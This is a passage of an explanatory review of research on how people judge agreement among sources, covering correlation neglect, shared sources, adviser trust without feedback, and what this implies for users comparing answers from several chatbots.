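Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty (1987) gave students arguments about the organisation of an exam. Some heard that the arguments came from three students who had thought about the matter independently, and others heard that they came from a committee of three. The independent students were more persuasive than the committee, which was no more persuasive than a single student. In both studies, participants learned from the description how the advisers were grouped and didn't have to infer it from a name that appeared in several texts.

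People can also track a chain of hearsay when they see it unfold. In a 2015 experiment that Mercier and Morin describe, every informant in one group had seen the relevant evidence. In a second group, only one person had seen it, and the members passed the information along from one to the next. Adults sided with the first group even when it had four members and the second had six. Four-year-olds did so only when the groups were the same size.

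People can notice that sources overlap without fully allowing for it. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018) compared three informants who each had their own piece of evidence with three who all had the same piece. Participants trusted the second group less, but still more than the evidence warranted. Whalen et al. calculated how much trust was warranted. The news experiments have no such benchmark, so this study is better evidence that a shared source can inflate trust.

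### Doubts about whether the experts were independent

Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes offered an explanation in 2022 that could reconcile these results. Five students who each report seeing a bear are clearly relying on what they saw themselves, but five economists who each predict growth may all have read the same official statistics. If readers suspect this, they have less reason to trust five economists more than one.

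In *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) showed American participants social media posts about an invented election. Four posts predicted that one candidate would win, and one predicted the opposite. The four posts cited either the same polling company or four different ones. Participants were more convinced when the posts cited different companies.

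According to Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, the researchers chose polls because they expected many participants to know that several polls predict an election better than one poll seen several times. The posts also made clear that the companies had worked separately and used different data.

Alister and colleagues tested whether this held for other subjects. They gave 111 people twelve claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged. Participants rated each claim from 0 to 100, read four posts that all supported or all opposed it, and rated it again. In one condition, four people each reposted a news story about a different piece of evidence, usually three university studies and one expert's testimony. In the other, all four reposted the same story. Participants moved towards the posts' view by about the same amount in both conditions.

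Having four different people write the posts may have distracted participants from the sources, so in the next experiment one person wrote all four. Four reposts of one story still persuaded the 109 new participants as much as reposts of four different stories did.

A difference appeared only in a third experiment, in which different people discussed a study directly and said how it had influenced their view. Even then, the effect was very small, according to a later paper by the same group. So the polling experiment may have worked because the companies were clearly independent of one another and the people posting clearly relied on them. In the first two experiments, someone who reposted a story with a general opinion might already have held that opinion.

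Sulik and colleagues found no sensitivity to shared sources either, in an experiment that required very little reading. They showed 200 participants five cartoon townspeople who watched television and then predicted who would win a local election. Participants gave their own estimate, saw the townspeople's predictions, and then revised their estimate. Either four of the townspeople watched the same channel and the fifth watched another, or the five were spread over four channels.

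Sulik and colleagues measured how far each participant moved towards the townspeople's average opinion, as a share of the distance between that average and the participant's starting opinion. The number of channels changed that share by about one percentage point, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Participants might reasonably have assumed that all local channels report the same polls, so the ambiguity explanation could cover this result too. The contrast was also weaker than in the news experiments, because the study compared two channels with four rather than one source with five.

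Mercier and Morin argue that people often respond to specific cues about where an opinion came from, such as a friend's hearsay or a boss's order, but generally ignore correlations that come without such an explanation. This broader distinction fits much of the evidence here. In one study they cite, participants learned that the errors of every pair of forecasters had a correlation of about 0.8. People in this line of research consistently fail to use such information.

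### Most people show little sensitivity

An average difference near zero could mean that everyone ignores shared sources, or that some people favour independent agreement and others favour the repeated source. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need many judgements from each person. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), by Manikya Alister and colleagues, 78 American adults each judged 60 claims. Almost all moved towards a consensus, but most responded the same way whether or not those who agreed had used separate sources.

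Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) give more detail in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, a conference paper based on the same design. They analysed data from 75 people, who worked through the 60 claims over two days and read four social media posts about each. On 20 claims the four posters agreed and cited separate sources, on 20 they agreed and cited the same source, and on 20 they split two against two. Each poster explained how the source had persuaded them, because the earlier experiments had suggested that such explanations mattered.

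When the posters agreed and used separate sources, the typical participant moved about 23 points further than when the posters were split. Whether the sources were separate or shared made an average difference of only 2 points. But 22% of participants were reliably more persuaded by separate sources, by a median of 9 points, and 8% by a shared source, also by 9 points. The other 70% showed no clear preference.

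Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) report in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* that 23% of participants in the 78-person study consistently preferred independent agreement. Some of the others preferred the shared source. Some who seemed indifferent may have had a slight preference, because 20 claims of each kind are too few to detect a preference of a point or two in one person.

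The small average also helps to explain the original result. Yousif and colleagues observed a difference of 2 points in their first experiment and close to that in the next two. With ratings as spread out as theirs, they would have needed about 1,600 people per group, instead of 80, to detect such a difference reliably. Their experiments show that any discount for these claims was small, but not that it was zero.

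The 60-claim design tested their other suggestion, that people notice shared sources when the answer is easier to know. Some claims were about events someone could have witnessed, such as a mayor saving a child from a burning building, and others were about forecasts or matters of taste. Agreement was more persuasive for the more knowable claims, but separate sources had no additional advantage over a shared source for those claims.

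This counts against the idea that knowability alone produced the bear result, but doesn't settle it, because the sources were always universities or news organisations, even for events that people could have witnessed. In the bear articles, readers heard from named students, each of whom could obviously have looked for themselves.

Several differences in method therefore explain most of the conflict. People discount a shared source heavily when the alternative is several eyewitnesses, or when a story makes it explicit that everyone is repeating one person. They also discount it when the sources are polls, whose independence is easy to understand. The discount shrinks to a few points or disappears when the sources are experts or studies that might overlap anyway, or when it is unclear whether the people citing the sources relied on them.

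### More repetitions make the source easier to notice

Most of these experiments used three or four agreeing reports, but Connor Desai and colleagues used ten. They first showed participants one post supporting genetically modified crops and one opposing them, then three batches of three supporting posts. Participants rated their confidence after each batch. Every supporting post cited a different expert from a different institution for one group, while for the other group, different news outlets all cited the same expert.

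Among the 132 people analysed, confidence rose by similar amounts in both groups after the first batch. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts opposing the crops, found the same pattern. The Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another, was about 7 in the first experiment and 38 in the second. These values are moderate and strong evidence, respectively, that the groups diverged.

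This shows that people can tell repetition from independent agreement after enough repetitions. But participants in the single-source group kept the confidence they had gained from the first few repetitions, even though they stopped gaining more. A user who compares three or four chatbots would still be in the range where the two groups responded alike.

The experiments may also overstate how well people notice that reports share a source. In the single-source condition, the researchers excluded anyone who later selected the wrong experts or more than two names, and these may have been the people who missed the repetition. Rating the same claim four times could also have made the repetition easier to notice.

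A simpler process may produce part of the early rise. People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar ideas are easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

*Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio, 2024) tested whether a headline seems truer when several people repeat it than when one person does. Across three experiments, 718 participants read news headlines mixed in with many others and later rated how true they seemed. Headlines they had seen before seemed truer than new ones. The increase was about the same whether one social media user had shared a headline several times or several users had each shared it, and whether or not the wording varied.

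Familiarity would make a claim somewhat more persuasive when four articles quote the same economist, even if readers never thought about consensus. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the bear articles also repeated a claim and their readers discounted it. Participants in Pillai and Fazio's experiments also had to remember who had shared each headline among dozens of unrelated ones, while a user who sees three answers side by side doesn't have to remember where each came from.

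### When citing the same source counts as vouching for it

The participants may have had good reason to give the repeated source some extra weight. In an example from Mercier and Morin, Patricia calls an acquaintance rude only because Lana told her so. Patricia has no observations of her own, but her willingness to believe Lana suggests that Lana is a reliable judge of such things. Journalists who could have quoted anyone but all chose the same economist might likewise be vouching for that economist.

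To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that half of all experts answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half guess. A journalist can partly tell them apart, and is twice as likely to cite a good expert as a guesser. If one journalist cites an expert, the odds are two to one that the expert is good, and the expert's answer is 70% likely to be right.

If four journalists separately judge the same expert and all cite them, the odds that the expert is good rise to sixteen to one, and the answer is 78% likely to be right. More journalists citing that expert can never raise this above 80%, because a good expert is right only 80% of the time. If the four journalists cite four different experts who all give the same answer, that answer is about 97% likely to be right.

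Vouching can therefore justify some increase in confidence, but far less than independent agreement would. Participants who rated single-source articles and articles citing separate experts about equally would be justified only if they also doubted that the separate experts were independent, since that doubt would make the articles citing them weaker evidence.

Some people seem to reason this way. Connor Desai and colleagues report that participants in earlier studies often described a frequently cited source as especially credible. Such reasoning could also explain the 8% of participants in the 60-claim study who found a shared source more persuasive.

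However, two experiments suggest that vouching is not the main explanation. Sulik and colleagues told some participants that the townspeople had chosen the channel they trusted most, and others that the channels were assigned at random. Only a chosen channel has anyone vouching for it, yet participants gave the townspeople's opinions about the same weight in either case. The researchers tested the overall effect of choice, but not whether choice made a shared channel more convincing than several separate ones.

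In the other experiment, a single person reposted the same story four times. This persuaded participants as much as four different stories did, even though no second person vouched for the story. Because every participant saw four posts, the experiment can't show whether the repeats persuaded people any more than the first post alone would have.

For AI models, the defence depends on how each model came to use the source. Suppose three chatbots with web search all cite the same health website. If each compared several sites and could have rejected this one, their choice is some evidence that the site is reliable. If the search engine simply listed it first for all three, they are more like the townspeople whose channel was assigned at random. If the user gave all three the same article to summarise, their agreement shows at most that they read it the same way.

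Chatbots that answer from their training may not have selected any particular source. If they repeat a claim from shared training text without assessing where it came from, their agreement gives the user no reason to think the original source passed any check.

Even models that assess their sources may make the same misjudgements. In the journalist example, the odds reach sixteen to one only because the four judge the expert separately. If four models always accepted and rejected the same experts, the odds would be only two to one and the answer would stay at 70%, the same as with one model. Kohli's nine models counted for about two independent votes on language inference, and if models overlap as much when they judge sources, nine endorsements would also count for about two.

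Matching answers also don't show that the models relied on the same evidence. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) tested language-model agents that debate medical questions and found that they can agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasoning behind it. Before treating agreement as support for a source's claim, a user would have to read each model's reasons and check whether it had examined the source or merely repeated it.

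## A laboratory test of counting the same signal twice

Most of the news experiments could show that readers treated repeated and separate sources alike, but not how confident the readers should have been. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) used numbers instead of articles and gave participants everything they needed to calculate the right answer. They could therefore measure exactly how far each person's answer was from the right one. They were testing for correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as independent, and so counting the shared part more than once.

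### Four numbers and three averages

Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four equally accurate computers, A to D, each generated an estimate that was equally likely to be too high or too low. In one task, the container held 10 items and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group of participants saw those four numbers. Without other information, the best estimate is their average, 7.75.

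The other group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The 12 came straight from computer A, and each of the other messages was the average of A's number and one other computer's. Enke and Zimmermann compare A to a press agency that supplies several newspapers, each of which also has its own source.

A participant could undo the averaging by doubling each of the last three messages and subtracting 12. This recovers 9, 10 and 0, so the right answer is still 7.75. Someone who just averaged the four messages would get 9.88, because A's number would have five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

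Here 9.1 is closer than 8 to the true number of items, but only by luck. Averaging the messages at face value gives an estimate that is right on average, but its squared error is 1.75 times as large as it needs to be. This loses enough information to make four computers about as useful as 2.3.

The second group knew about the averaging. The instructions explained it with a diagram and a worked example, and participants could start only after they had answered a set of questions correctly. Some questions required them to calculate the averaged messages from example numbers.

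The main experiment had 94 participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, split equally between the two groups. Each did ten tasks, with five minutes per task and no feedback in between. The researchers paid each participant for accuracy on one randomly chosen task. Another 94 people did the same tasks for higher stakes.

Across all 188 participants, the two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, and each time the answers of the group that saw averages were shifted toward A's number. In one of these tasks, the container held 46,422 items, but A drew only 12,340. The correct estimate from the four numbers was about 38,900. The group that saw them directly gave a median answer close to that, while the group that saw averages gave about 30,300. In the one task without a significant difference, the face-value answer was only 8% above the correct one.

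At the normal stakes, people who saw averages earned about €2.70 less than the others, or almost half of what participants earned on average for accuracy.

### Most people corrected fully or hardly at all

To compare tasks with such different numbers, Enke and Zimmermann used a naivety parameter, which measures how far an answer lies along the way from the correct answer to the face-value answer:

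naivety = (answer given − correct answer) / (face-value answer − correct answer).

Someone who fully undoes the averaging scores 0, and someone who ignores it scores 1. In the example, the median answer of 9.1 gives (9.1 − 7.75) / (9.88 − 7.75), or about 0.64. Each participant's overall score was the median of their scores on the ten tasks. The median participant scored 0.68 with averaged messages and 0.05 with independent numbers.

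But few participants scored near 0.68. The scores clustered around 0 and 1, so most people either undid the averaging or largely ignored it. The size of each group depends on how strictly one counts. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with two types of people. In it, 17% of people fell into a group that corrected almost perfectly, and 83% into a group with an average naivety of 0.79.

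In a later experiment with the same messages, though, nearly half of the participants had overall scores within 0.25 of zero. The model may give a lower figure because it uses every answer, so a person who corrects on most tasks but makes a few large mistakes can be classified as naive.

Participants with better school grades and higher scores on a reasoning test were less naive. Effort mattered much less. When the researchers raised the payment for a perfect answer from €10 to €30, people spent 20 to 25 seconds longer on each task, but median naivety fell only from 0.68 to 0.65.

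In the later experiment, 288 people in markets of eight traded assets whose value was the number they were trying to estimate. They learned the true value after every round and could see everyone else's offers. Prices in the markets with averaged messages were still pulled towards A's number, and the pull did not weaken over ten rounds. More naive traders bought when prices were too high, sold when they were too low, and earned less.

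### Noticing the overlap and calculating with it

People could have failed because they didn't see that the overlap mattered, or because they saw it and couldn't do the algebra. Enke and Zimmermann ran several more versions with new participants to find out which.

| Version | Participants | Median naivety |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent numbers | 47 | 0.05 |
| Three of the four messages averaged with A's number | 47 | 0.68 |
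| The same, with triple stakes | 47 | 0.65 |
| Two messages, one of them an average | 47 | 0.00 |
| Four messages made from two numbers | 47 | 0.25 |
| Averaged and independent tasks in turn | 47 | 0.02 |
| Averaged messages, with a hint to think about the averaging | 46 | 0.09 |
| Averaged messages, with advice to recover the original numbers | 47 | 0.00 |

The bias essentially disappeared when there were only two computers and two messages. If the computers drew 12 and 9, for instance, participants would see 12 and 10.5. This version was very easy, as Enke and Zimmermann acknowledge, because the second message was already the correct answer. Participants only had to copy it, although they still had to realise that they shouldn't average it with the 12.

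The next version kept the two computers but gave participants four messages: A's number twice, the average of the two numbers, and a mixture of three parts A to one part B. With draws of 12 and 9, the messages would be 12, 12, 10.5 and 11.25. The average was the correct answer, and participants could still copy it, so the arithmetic was no harder than before. Yet the extra messages, which contained no new information, brought the bias back. Average naivety was 0.34 higher than with two messages, an increase almost as large as the effect of averaging in the main experiment (0.38).

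In another version, the instructions described both the averaged and the independent arrangement, and participants switched between them from task to task, learning before each task which one applied. Nobody told them how to undo the averaging, but average naivety on the tasks with averaged messages fell from 0.54 to 0.29. That is close to the 0.24 average in the main experiment among people who saw independent numbers, whose scores reflect mistakes other than double counting. Seeing both arrangements therefore removed most of the bias caused by the overlap.

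A hint worked about as well. The hint was to "think carefully about what the intermediaries do" (the intermediaries were the imaginary machines that took the averages) and what this implied for the messages. Telling participants outright to average the computers' original numbers did no better than the hint, which suggests that most of them could do the calculation once they saw the need for it.

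Small differences between the medians in the table mean little, because when people cluster at two extremes, a few of them switching can move the median a long way. In another version, Enke and Zimmermann gave 46 people the original averaged messages but let them start as soon as they had finished reading the instructions, and their median naivety was 0.24. The evidence that people fail to notice the repeated signal is that several versions had effects in the same direction, so it doesn't depend on the exact size of any one effect.

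Two other versions strengthen that case by ruling out the idea that people just average whatever numbers they see. In the first, the intermediaries multiplied three of the independent numbers by 1.5, and almost everyone corrected for it.

In the second, machines added a known amount to each of the three averaged messages. For the container of 10 items, the amount was −6, so participants saw 12, 4.5, 5 and 0, which average 5.38. The median answer was 9, close to the 9.88 that people would get by removing the −6 but ignoring the overlap. Participants noticed the distortion in individual messages, but many missed the overlap between them.

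"Noticing" here means realising that the way the messages were made should change one's answer. Many participants missed this, even though they knew how the messages were made and had calculated some themselves. Enke and Zimmermann suggest that people may not realise there is a double-counting problem, or may not realise they can solve it by recovering the original numbers, but they can't distinguish the two failures in their experiments. They also caution that pointing out an overlap in one setting may not help people spot one in another.

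### Two newspaper forecasts

Enke and Zimmermann also tested the bias with real newspaper articles, since few people get their news from computers that take averages. They asked 151 people to predict how much the German economy would grow in 2012. Everyone read an article about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Some also read an earlier article in which one of those institutes, in Halle, predicted 1.3%. The article about the joint forecast named the Halle institute as a contributor, so the joint figure already included its information.

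People who read only about the joint forecast gave a median prediction of 0.82%. Those who read both articles gave a median of 1.1%, exactly halfway between the two forecasts.

The second group might have suspected that the joint forecast had not taken proper account of the Halle institute's view. Of the 56 participants the researchers asked about this, only seven said they suspected it, 23 said they did not, and the rest didn't know. The difference remained significant among the 23 who did not. The right answer is still less clear here than in the container task, because a joint forecast might not give every institute's information its proper weight.

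People corrected for the overlap between two messages in the laboratory, but not between two newspaper articles. The most likely reason is that the laboratory instructions spelled out the overlap, while newspaper readers had to find it in a list of institutes. If so, asking two chatbots instead of five does not protect against double counting.

### When three matching signals point the wrong way

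In the container task, ignoring the overlap pulls an estimate too far towards one source, but it can't make people believe the opposite of what the evidence supports. Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026), in *Too Good to Be True – Individual and Collective Decision-Making with Misleading Signals*, studied a game in which it can, because three matching signals are evidence against the colour they show, a strong form of the paradox of unanimity.

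In the game described in their 2020 plan for the experiment, a computer picks a red or a blue urn with equal probability, and participants have to say which. Three-fifths of the balls in each urn match its colour. Participants normally see three balls drawn at random with replacement. But when the urn is red, there is a 50% chance that all three signals will be blue regardless of what is in the urn. (For some participants the colours were reversed.) Participants know these rules.

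| Blue signals out of three | Chance that the urn is blue | Chance if the signals were always independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 77% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 1 | 57% | 40% |
| 0 | 37% | 23% |

A person who sees three blue signals and treats them as independent would be 77% confident in blue, 48 percentage points above the correct 29%. Two blue signals and a red one are much better evidence for blue than three blue signals, because the red signal proves that the draws were genuine. Even one blue and two red signals slightly favour blue, since a red urn produces mixed signals only half as often as it would if the draws were always genuine.

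Someone who always followed the majority of the signals would therefore be right less than 49% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The best strategy, choosing blue when the signals are mixed and red when they all match, is right 68% of the time.

Some participants decided alone after seeing all three signals. Others decided in groups of three. Each member saw one signal, could tell the others what it was, and then voted. Fehrler and colleagues planned to have 100 people in each version of the individual game and 100 groups in each version of the group game. They found that participants performed poorly overall and that groups and individuals differed only slightly in accuracy. Discussion with other people therefore does not reliably correct the mistake, at least when they face the same puzzle.

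Participants could do poorly in this game without trusting unanimous signals too much. Someone who understood that three blue signals were suspicious could still misjudge one blue and two red, where the right answer is also surprising. Still, the game shows that agreement is hard to use well even when people fully know the rules behind it.

### From known overlap to AI advice

People who ask several chatbots the same question don't know how much the answers overlap. By the effective-votes formula, which *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) also derives for reports from many AI agents, three chatbots are worth about 2.1 votes if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but less than 1.2 if it is 0.8. Even a user who noticed the overlap wouldn't know how much to discount the agreement.

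This makes correlation neglect more likely among chatbot users than among the students in Bonn, many of whom ignored an overlap they could have calculated exactly. But the users' task is easier in one respect, because they don't have to recover a hidden number. Being somewhat less confident whenever chatbots agree would already be an improvement, and a vague suspicion that AI models resemble one another might be enough for that, though it would not have produced the right answer in the container task.

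The container task also asked participants for a best estimate but not how sure they were, whereas trust inflation concerns confidence. The averaged messages still contained all four original numbers. If those numbers had all been the same, the averages would have matched them, and someone who took four matching messages at face value would have made no mistake. With chatbots, the danger is in matching answers, because they may not be based on separate evidence.

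The urn game is closer to AI advice in this respect, although unanimous agreement among chatbots will rarely be evidence against their answer. In the measurements of language models, unanimous answers were more reliable than majority answers. The main risk for a user is therefore overconfidence in an answer that is still probably right.

A chatbot's answer can also overlap with what the user already believes, for instance if both came from the same website. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats their own information and the AI's as independent when they are not. Overlap hurts this person because the advice contains less new information and because they give the shared part too much weight. The model assumes this behaviour, citing Enke and Zimmermann among others, so it can show how much harm the mistake would do but not how often people make it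 with AI.

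## Advice from several people with overlapping information

In Enke and Zimmermann's container task, the numbers came from computers and participants had no prior opinion to defend. People who ask others for advice often already have an opinion, and they also have to decide which advisers to trust.

Psychologists study both problems with the judge-adviser procedure. The participant, called the judge, answers a question and usually says how confident they are. The judge then sees the answers of one or more advisers, and gives a final answer and a new confidence rating. If a judge first estimates that a dish has 100 calories, sees an adviser's estimate of 200 and settles on 130, the judge has moved 30% of the way towards the advice. If the adviser also says 100, the judge's answer can't move any closer to the advice, so only the confidence rating can show the effect of the agreement.

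### Confidence when advisers share evidence

Advisers often work from some of the same facts, as when two doctors read the same X-ray. In *Confidence in aggregation of expert opinions*, Budescu and Rantilla (2000) modelled a person who receives forecasts of one event from several equally good experts, each of whom has seen some of the available cues (pieces of evidence). In the model, the person's confidence falls as the perceived variance of the combined forecast rises, so confidence should depend on how many experts there are, how many cues they saw and how much those cues overlap.

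Averaging forecasts divides their variance by the effective number of votes, which is smaller than the number of experts when their information overlaps. Averaging three independent forecasts removes two-thirds of the variance, but if the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, it removes only one-third. A judge who understood this would gain less confidence from three doctors who had read the same X-ray than from three who had each examined something different.

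Budescu and Rantilla's two experiments supported the model's main predictions about what raises and lowers confidence. But Budescu and Yu (2007), in *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors*, found an exception. Their three studies varied how well the cues predicted the event and how strongly the cues were correlated with one another, and the correlation made no difference to people's confidence. The best predictors of confidence were how predictable the event seemed, how much the advisers agreed and how confident they said they were.

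Budescu and Yu attribute this to "system neglect", a tendency to react to the signals one sees and ignore the system that produced them. Correlated cues make advisers agree more often, so a judge who responds to agreement but not to correlation will tend to be most confident when agreement provides the least evidence.

The way people combine forecasts may partly protect them from counting shared evidence twice. *To Bayes or Not to Bayes?*, an earlier paper by Budescu and Yu, contrasts averaging the advisers' forecasts with combining them by Bayes' theorem as if they were independent. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having an illness before any tests, and two doctors each put the probability at 70%. Averaging gives 70%, which is right if both doctors relied on the same X-ray. The Bayesian method gives 84%, which is right if they used separate evidence. People who average therefore avoid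 double counting in the forecast itself, though they may still be too sure of it.

### Advisers selected because they agree

*Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) reports the clearest case of confidence and accuracy moving in opposite directions. Participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt or a bowl of rice and rated their confidence. They then saw three other people's estimates, which the experimenters had selected because they agreed with the participant's own, and revised their first estimate. Participants received a bonus for accuracy.

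According to details quoted in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*, participants read on screen in half of the trials that the three estimates had been drawn at random from a pool of 100. In the other half, they read that these were the three estimates in the pool closest to their own first estimate.

Suppose the yogurt has 250 calories and a participant guesses 150. Three estimates drawn at random from a pool of 100 might be 120, 240 and 310, and averaging them with the participant's own gives 205. The three estimates closest to the participant's might be 145, 150 and 160, which give an average of about 151. A pool of that size will usually contain three estimates near any plausible guess, right or wrong, so finding them is hardly evidence that the guess is right.

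In a study by Yaniv and colleagues, participants' final estimates were more accurate after advice from randomly chosen advisers, but their confidence rose only after advice selected for being closest to their own opinions. They could bet on their final estimates, and did so 58% of the time after selected advice and 42% of the time after random advice. Participants knew on each trial how the opinions had been chosen.

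The rise in confidence after selected advice is nearly all trust inflation, because the advice contained so little information. People made the opposite mistake with the random advice, which improved their estimates without raising their confidence, probably because the advisers visibly disagreed. Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to how consistent opinions are and neglect why they agree.

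In a comment on *Decision-making for a social world*, Yaniv added that participants had no reason to suspect the advisers of conspiring. People might be warier of a consensus if they thought somebody had arranged it to mislead them.

The selected estimates were also closer together, so the experiment can't show how much people would discount the same numbers if only the explanation changed. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) come closer to testing this in *How wise is the crowd*. They first showed 200 British participants the estimates of players in unspecified games. Participants' confidence in their own guess at the answer averaged 4.56 on a seven-point scale when the estimates were close together and 3.19 when they were far apart.

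Another 200 people saw only sets of three similar estimates. They were slightly more confident when the players had talked at length beforehand (4.03) than when the players had answered independently (3.78). The extra confidence may be justified, because discussion often makes groups more accurate.

A third experiment, with 199 people, gave participants a better reason to doubt the experts' agreement. Experts predicted the price of a stock, and in one version all of them had invested in it and would profit if others believed a particular price. Participants rated the experts as more accurate when their predictions were similar, but the increase was 0.89 points in this version, compared with 1.88 points when the experts had no stake, so participants discounted the agreement by about half. Since the experts would all have wanted to name the same price whatever they believed, a larger discount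 would have been reasonable, although a rating scale can't show exactly how large.

### What people believe about redundant sources

People who can choose their advisers could avoid these problems by looking for independent ones. Whether they do depends partly on how they think errors work. Jack Soll studied this in *Intuitive Theories of Information* (1999) by asking participants which sources they would rather consult when combining several estimates.

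Soll distinguished bias from random error. A bathroom scale may be biased, so that it always reads a kilogram too high, and it may also have random error, so that its readings vary from one weighing to the next. Many participants correctly thought that bias averages out only across different sources. But they also thought that random error averages out only across repeated estimates from the same source, when in fact it averages out just as well across different sources.

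Suppose that scales of the same make differ in bias, with a variance of 1, and that each reading also has random error with a variance of 4. Averaging two readings from one scale gives an expected squared error of 3, because averaging halves the random part to 2 but leaves the bias part at 1. Taking one reading from each of two equally good scales with separate biases halves both parts, for a total of 2.5. Using two scales is therefore better, even though random error is much larger than bias, but people with the mistaken theory would use one scale twice.

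Some of Soll's participants reasoned correctly, and others disliked mixing sources under any circumstances. This may help explain why, in Yousif and colleagues' fourth experiment, only half of the participants said they would find articles more believable if each cited its own source. A chatbot user with the mistaken theory might ask one model the same question three times instead of asking three models once each.

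People can also make their advisers' opinions less independent. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2026, co-written by Soll; appears in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*) notes that people asking for advice sometimes reveal their own tentative conclusion first. An adviser who then agrees may partly be repeating that conclusion.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People also use agreement to judge the advisers themselves. In the first experiment by Pfänder and colleagues, participants rated players with similar estimates as better at the game (4.75 out of seven) than players whose estimates were far apart (3.52). This inference can be sensible. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) explain how agreement lets people learn whom to trust even if they never find out who was right.

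Imagine a judge who answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 70 right, but never learns which ones. One adviser is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the judge. This adviser agrees with the judge on 56 of the 70 questions the judge got right. The adviser is also wrong on 6 of the 30 the judge got wrong, and since each question has only one wrong answer, they agree on those too, for a total of 62 agreements. A second adviser, who also errs independently but is right only 60% of the time, agrees with the judge on 42 of the 70 and 12 of the 30, for a total of 54. The judge can therefore identify the better adviser by counting agreements.

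In general, if the judge's accuracy is a and the adviser's is b, they agree on a share of questions equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

When a judge answers two-option questions correctly 70% of the time, an adviser who is 10 percentage points more accurate than another will agree with the judge 4 points more often. The rate of agreement is a better guide to an adviser's accuracy when the judge is more accurate. A judge who guesses will agree with every independent adviser half the time, and so cannot use agreement to tell which advisers are more accurate.

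The formula fails when the adviser and the judge make the same mistakes. The last two advisers in this table come from Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, with the numbers scaled up to 100 questions.

| Adviser | Agrees when the judge is right (70 questions) | Agrees when the judge is wrong (30 questions) | Total agreements | Judge is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 56 | 6 | 62 | 90% |
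| 60% accurate, independent errors | 42 | 12 | 54 | 78% |
| 60% accurate, shares the judge's errors | 55 | 25 | 80 | 69% |
| 80% accurate, makes different errors | 55 | 5 | 60 | 92% |

A judge who counts agreements would rank the third adviser highest, although that adviser's agreement is no evidence that the judge is right. The judge is right on 70% of all questions but on only 69% of those where the two agree, so agreement should slightly lower the judge's confidence. The fourth adviser agrees with the judge much less often, but when they do agree, the chance that the judge is right rises from 70% to 92%.

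### Learning whom to trust without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung used a task that suited this arithmetic. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which had more. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After each answer, participants heard a recorded voice give the opinion of one of several virtual advisers, and then gave a final answer. Roughly half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

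In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers erred independently of the participants. Accurate advisers earned more trust and had more influence, and these effects did not differ reliably between participants who received feedback and those who did not. But each group had only 23 people, and among those without feedback, the effect of accuracy on trust ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

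The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated the effects of agreement and accuracy. Besides the last two advisers in the table, participants met one who was 80% accurate and agreed with them 80% of the time, and one who was 60% accurate and agreed with them 60% of the time. With feedback on the right answers, the advisers' accuracy accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust ratings and their agreement for about 6%. Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often. Agreement accounted for about 18% of the variation, and accuracy had no detectable effect.

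People used the advice somewhat better than their ratings suggested. Even without feedback, accurate advisers changed people's confidence slightly more than inaccurate ones did, although agreement had a larger effect. Pescetelli and Yeung think people noticed how sure they had felt when each adviser disagreed. If a judge is 80% sure and an adviser disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the adviser is right. A disagreement should therefore count heavily against the adviser when the judge is sure and hardly at all when the judge is guessing. An adviser who shares the judge's errors agrees unusually often on questions where the judge feels unsure, and those agreements count less in the adviser's favour.

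This helps only if people feel unsure when they are wrong. In the third experiment, all the advisers were about 70% accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but differed in when they agreed. One agreed mostly when participants were correct and confident, as someone with the same biases might. Another agreed mostly when participants were correct but unsure, and a third adviser showed no pattern.

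The 23 people analysed who had no feedback gave their highest trust ratings to the adviser who agreed with them when they were confident. The 25 with feedback trusted that adviser least and preferred the one who agreed with them when they were unsure, whose advice was more useful. The evidence for the first result is weaker, because the group without feedback trusted their favourite significantly more than the adviser whose agreement followed no pattern, but not significantly more than the one who agreed when they were unsure.

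In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) studied how people choose whom to hear from. In nine experiments with 360 participants in total, people got to know two computer-generated advisers and then chose between them on each question. Some judged dots, while others decided whether historical events happened before or after a given date. Without feedback, people tended to choose advisers who agreed with them. When one adviser was more accurate and the other agreed with them more often, people who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the choices of those without feedback varied widely.

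Feedback does not fully correct people's overtrust in advisers. In three studies in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), people watched advisers predict how a stock would perform and repeatedly learned whether the predictions were right. They still overestimated the advisers' accuracy and bet on their predictions more than their actual accuracy warranted.

### Groups that trust themselves

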